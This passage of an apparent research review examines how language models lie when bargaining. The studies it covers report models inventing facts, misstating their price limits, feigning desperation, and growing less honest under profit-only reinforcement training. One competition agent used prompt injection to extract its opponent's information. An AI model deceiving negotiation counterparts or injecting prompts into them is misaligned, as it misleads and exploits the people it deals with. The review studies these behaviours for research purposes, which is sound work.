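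Many misleading statements about price are hard to classify. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between models, gives the example of a seller that would accept $1.29 but presents $1.95 as a fair price. A buyer might infer that the seller can't go much lower, but the judge might treat "fair" as an opinion.

The lie rate is the number of lies per message. Against other models, the basic version of GPT-5 had a rate of 0.23, or about 1.4 lies in six messages. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate among the basic versions, at 0.40.

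These figures are rough. Zhu and colleagues had eight models judge the same negotiations, and the models agreed only weakly about lies (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.755 with the average of two human annotators' counts, which correlated at 0.64 with each other. The researchers chose GPT-5 as the judge because it matched the annotators best on these 96 transcripts, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

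The researchers also kept full transcripts of the sessions with students and know what private instructions each side had. The same judge could therefore count GPT-5's lies to the students and the students' lies to GPT-5, but the paper reports neither count.

Negotiations between models hint at what such a count might show. In Service Quote, the basic version of GPT-5 told 0.29 lies per message and the planning version told 0.13. If GPT-5 lied to students at similar rates in Main Street, the planning version lied less than half as often as the basic version and got at least as large a share of the pie. But the opponents and the scenario were different, and planning could have helped GPT-5 enough to hide any disadvantage of lying less.

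Zhu and colleagues also looked at whether lying was associated with better results when models negotiated multi-term deals with each other. Each additional lie per message that a model told relative to its opponent was associated with a share of the pie 3.2 percentage points larger (p = .001). For a negotiator that sends six messages, that is six extra lies for about 3 points. The analysis adjusts for which models were playing, but not for how much each one demanded. A model that opens with a bigger demand may tell more lies to defend it, and might have won the larger share without lying. O'Connor and Carnevale's study of people had a similar problem.

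### From menus to free text

On IAGO, a lying agent has to rely on set sentences such as "I like the shipments of spices best," but a language model can add a story. If a person writes that they are opening a bakery and need spices and bananas, the agent could reply that its own café runs out of spices every month. This supports the same false ranking, but it also responds to what the person just said and gives them a reason to believe the ranking. It also gives them more to check, since they could ask what the café serves. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether such details make a lie more convincing.

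The wording of a lie can also affect whether a researcher counts it. The judge in *PieArena* would probably count the café as an invented fact but ignore the plain claim to like spices best. Either lie may leave the person with the same false belief about what the agent wants. A study of free-text lying would therefore benefit from asking people, after they bargain, how they think the agent ranks the goods.

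People bargaining with a language model can write freely, so they can ask why an agent that claims to love spices keeps asking for iron. But the model can make up an excuse on the spot, such as having already promised the iron to a customer. A scripted agent could give that excuse only if its designer had anticipated the objection and written the reply in advance.

A language model can also collect the information it needs to lie well without a special procedure. Gratch and colleagues worked out which questions an agent should ask before telling the fixed-pie lie. In *PieArena*, the notes prompt only instructs the model to list how much the other side values each term and mark each entry as stated by the other side or guessed.

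The agent can use this list honestly or dishonestly. On the four-good table, it might record that the person values spices and bananas highly. An honest agent would offer these in return for iron and gold, while a lying agent would claim to want them too. The planning prompt recommends the trade but doesn't forbid the agent from pretending that giving up the spices and bananas is a sacrifice.

Agents that are good at finding trades could have less use for lying. In SnyderMed, pairs of students achieved 87% of the highest possible total gain on average, while pairs of GPT-5 agents that reached a deal achieved 96%. The highest total gain on the four-good table is 62 points (70 minus the two fallbacks of 4). Raising the total gain from 87% to 96% of that would add about 5.6 points, or 2.8 for each side if they shared it equally. The fixed-pie lie gains the agent 6 points, so the agent could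 gain almost half as much from better trading, without harming the person.

This comparison is only illustrative, because GPT-5 negotiated against a copy of itself in SnyderMed. It may find fewer trades with a person who responds differently. But the comparison shows why a high score for a language model is weak evidence that its lies worked.

### An honest version of the same agent

None of these studies compares a language model that lies to people with an otherwise identical honest one, so they don't show how much the model gains or the person loses because of the lies.

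*AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a registered field experiment on Xianyu, has the advantage of a real market. Participants bargain with sellers for a limited number of rounds, with different kinds of help from generative AI. The experiment varies whether the AI provides information or strategy and how involved people stay, but not whether the AI's messages are true. It includes products with more and less transparent prices, which would suit a study of lying because sellers can more easily check a buyer's claim about the market price when prices are transparent.

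Adding "be honest" to a model's prompt would not be enough to create a good control. The instruction might make the model concede sooner or reveal its limit unasked, which would lower its earnings for reasons other than telling the truth. The model might also ignore the instruction, as many people in Rogers and colleagues' live chat did, so researchers would have to check what it wrote.

One solution is to generate the offers separately from the messages. *FishBargain* uses one component to extract prices, another to plan the bargaining policy and a third to write the messages. Researchers could build a similar agent, keep its rules for making offers the same in every condition, and vary the message-writing component so that the agent tells the truth, lies or openly declines to answer. They would also need to test both fair and greedy demands, because in Nazari, Lucas and Gratch's first experiment,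 lying made people more satisfied only with the greedy agent.

The results from Main Street give a rough idea of how many people such an experiment would need. The confidence interval that Zhu and colleagues report implies that pie shares had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. If other tasks varied as much, an experiment with two equal groups would need these numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

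| True gain from lying, as a share of the pie | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 12.7 percentage points (the fixed-pie lie on the four-good table, if everyone believes it) | About 33 |
| 5 percentage points | About 210 |
| 2 percentage points | About 1,300 |

A fairly small experiment could therefore detect a lie that nearly always works. But if a skilled model gains only a little more by lying than by bargaining honestly, even 144 people split into two groups would probably be too few. An experiment of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the gain only if it were about 8.5 percentage points or more.

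Language models might reduce the number of people needed for studies. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a design that combines observations of people with a model's predictions of their behaviour, without treating the two as interchangeable. The human data keep the estimates valid, and good predictions make them more precise. The reduction would be small if models predict people's reactions to lies badly, which is a real risk because some models readily concede where a person would not.

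## Language models that misreport preferences when bargaining with other programs

Having language models bargain with each other costs little. The 1,280 negotiations between commercial models in *Used Car Salesbots?* cost roughly $1,000, or about 80 cents each, including the fees for a model that judged them. Researchers can therefore vary a model's instructions and private information far more than they could with people. The results show what models tend to say and what they gain from other models by saying it.

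### Pretending to be desperate

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which models play simple bargaining games. In one game, a seller whose product cost 40 units of an invented currency bargains with a buyer willing to pay up to 60, and each knows only its own figure. In another, two agents have up to eight rounds to divide $100, and they get nothing if they fail.

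The researchers told one copy of GPT-4 to "fake being desperate" and beg for more, and another to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each played 80 games of each type against a copy of GPT-4 given neither instruction. According to the abstract, pretending to be desperate raised the agent's payoff by 20%.

Pretending to be desperate is an odd bluff because it makes a negotiator's alternative seem worse than it is, and a purely self-interested opponent would respond by offering less. It can only work if the opponent makes concessions to someone in need, as GPT-4 apparently did.

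The cunning agent got the larger share in 82% of the $100 games that had a winner. But it averaged only about $49, roughly the same as GPT-4 without the instruction, because some games ended with no deal. The win rate excludes those games.

Bianchi and colleagues didn't count false statements, so their results show how much the model earned under the instructions but not how often it lied. They also didn't run a control in which the model made the same demands without inventing hardship. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), which uses the same buying and selling game, warns that too much emotional pressure can provoke resistance.

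### Warm and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents, which all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, bargained about 120,000 times over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance, but they didn't measure lying. One of the researchers rated a sample to check the scores.

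Warm agents reached more deals. In the negotiations with several terms, they earned fewer points per deal but more points overall. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they reached, but those deals had a lower joint value.

Experiments on lying need to allow for these effects, because a model told to deceive may also become colder or more forceful.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to get the information that a lying agent needs, then pressed for better terms without needing to lie about its own preferences. It ranked in the bottom 4% of agents in opponents' ratings of the experience.

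The best all-round agent planned at length before bargaining and kept its plan hidden, which at most counts as withholding information. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction.

### Secret price limits

*Used Car Salesbots?* directly examines claims about walk-away values. A buyer and a seller negotiate over something cheap, such as a kilogram of rice. The seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00, so some price always suits both. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and a price at the same time. They trade at the midpoint once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

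In some negotiations, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing its opponent's. GPT-5.2 then rated how honest the informed side was about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lying, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 3 and 4 meant increasing openness.

Each model bargained with a copy of itself 80 times in each condition. The shares below are percentages of the difference between the two limits.

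| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's honesty | Informed buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 28.7% | 1.02 | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28.1% | 1.01 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 32.7% | 1.16 | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 40.8% | 1.26 | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 41.7% | 1.23 | 34.5% |

The honesty scores are all close to 1, but they can't be converted into a rate of lying. An agent that lied in half its negotiations and openly withheld its limit in the other half would also average 1. The researchers say that outright lies were rare but misleading claims were common. In one negotiation, though, a seller using Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

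The informed side always got the smaller share, much less than the 43% to 56% that each side got when both knew both limits. Game theory predicts the opposite. The misleading claims therefore didn't give the informed agents an advantage. These agents might have done even worse without the claims, but no condition tested this by requiring an informed agent to tell the truth.

The paper gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. The first, in the results section, is that credulous, uninformed agents made concessions that hurt them, but those agents came out ahead. The second, in the conclusion, is that the informed side's claims weren't credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed side's opening offers escaped scrutiny.

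The second explanation is more plausible. Suppose the seller's limit is $1.50 and the buyer's is $2.50. A seller that knows both might ask for $2.00, the even split, while a buyer that knows only the seller's range might open at $1.20. If they concede at the same pace, they meet at $1.60, which gives the seller 10 cents and the buyer 90 cents.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, also found that opening offers largely determined the deal when models negotiated over several terms. Their agents could accurately describe what the other side wanted but didn't reliably get better deals from knowing it. This would seriously handicap a model trying the fixed-pie lie, which requires using the other side's ranking to its own advantage.

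*Used Car Salesbots?* also compares the five models' average honesty with their average earnings, and finds that their earnings barely differ. This comparison can't show whether lying raises earnings, because each model negotiated against a copy of itself, and one copy lost whatever the other gained from the price. Since at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, every model had to average about half of the available gains.

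Models don't always exploit private information. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), some buyers had a private reason to order more than others. These "high-type" buyers could benefit by posing as low-type ones, but on average they did so in only 13.8% of their turns. They did so least when they were impatient, which is when theory predicts they should do it most. This suggests the models weren't calculating when the pretence would benefit them.

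### Training a model for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for getting a larger share of the gains. It tested the trained model against an untrained copy.

A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the difference between the two limits, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. A trained seller moved the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. The researchers conclude that training for profit makes agents better at bargaining and less honest.

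However, the judge saw both sides' limits and the whole conversation, including the offers, so it might have rated a tough offer as misleading even if the accompanying message was harmless. The paper gives some reason to suspect this. In one example, a model trained to play both roles wrote almost the same bland pleasantries as before while making much more aggressive offers. The researchers say the problem was in the offers, not the language. Yet in negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit, the trained seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 or 0.43.

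To test whether the judge is penalising hard bargaining, researchers could pair the untrained model's messages with the trained model's offers and ask the judge to rate the result. If the honesty rating still fell, the offers would be the cause.

### Which statements count as lies

Zhu and colleagues' GPT-5 judge used a narrower definition of lying, which left out false preference statements and tough offers. For Service Quote, where the two sides negotiate only over price, the table gives the number of lies per message and the average share of the pie against other models, with and without the private planning notes.

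| Model | Lies, basic | Share, basic | Lies, planning | Share, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.29 | 63% | 0.13 | 60% |
| Grok-4 | 0.21 | 53% | 0.25 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.38 | 52% | 0.62 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.36 | 45% | 0.23 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 42% | 0.38 | 43% |

The basic version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied more often than the basic version of any other model but got a much smaller share than GPT-5. With the planning instructions, GPT-4.1 lied more and earned less, while Claude Opus 4.5 lied less and earned more. Planning could also have changed their offers, so these comparisons don't show how lying affected their earnings.

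Many models lied more in Service Quote than in negotiations with several terms. The lying rate for o4-mini-high rose from 0.06 to 0.47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs or urgency are hard to check when price is the only issue. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that o4-mini was the most prone to inventing alternative deals.

The paper's definition of lying may explain part of the gap. When only price is at stake, an agent that lies will probably misstate its limit or invent a fact, and the judge counts both as lies. When there are several terms, an agent can lie about which ones matter to it, which the judge doesn't count.

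The lie counts also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5's counts matched those of Zhu and colleagues' human annotators fairly well, but the correlation with the human counts was only 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.21 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT judges also found about 0.06 more lies per message in GPT models' negotiations than expected from other judges' counts. That could account for most of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4 in the table.

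Abdulhai and colleagues compared the bargaining task from Facebook's experiment with three others, such as persuading someone to donate to charity. The bargaining task ranked as the most deceptive of the four when they counted false statements, with about 40% of messages containing something false, but as the least deceptive when they measured how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth.

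Even the belief scores need careful interpretation, because a positive score may not mean that the listener was misled. The raw measure is negative when a conversation brings the listener closer to the truth, and Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. With no instruction to deceive, the eight models averaged about 0.30 in the bargaining task, from 0.11 for a Mistral model to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini. If the rescaling was even, 0.5 would mean no change, and listeners would usually have ended up better informed.

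The models became more deceptive when told to deceive, but markedly less deceptive in this task when told to maximise their own score. The second result seems to conflict with the effect of training for profit in *Used Car Salesbots?*, but an instruction may work differently from training, and the two studies measured different things. The comparison of instructions was based on the listener's beliefs, not points, so it doesn't show which instruction earned the most.

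### Why people may react differently

Models may accept claims that a person would question. The listener in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments was not told to suspect deception. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, one trained seller got an average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers often agreed to lose money. People who knew their limit would probably have refused, whatever the seller said.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation in which believing a false claim may have hurt both sides. A buyer using GPT-5.1 offered 23.3 to a seller using Claude Sonnet 5. The seller said this was below its cost, although it would have made a profit of 0.9. The buyer repeated the false claim in a later explanation and eventually offered 26, which would have given the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. The seller refused that too, and both got nothing.

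Many of these experiments also pair a model with a copy of itself. A model that tends to make a certain kind of appeal may also tend to give in to it, as GPT-4 perhaps did with feigned desperation. The same appeal might fail on a person, who doesn't share those habits, or it might work better, since people can feel sympathy or embarrassment.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a seller could mislead the same buyer 80 times without losing its trust. Boles and colleagues' participants, by contrast, punished the liars they discovered. Vaccaro and colleagues had agents rate their opponents after each negotiation, but an agent that gave a bad rating had no later chance to act on it.
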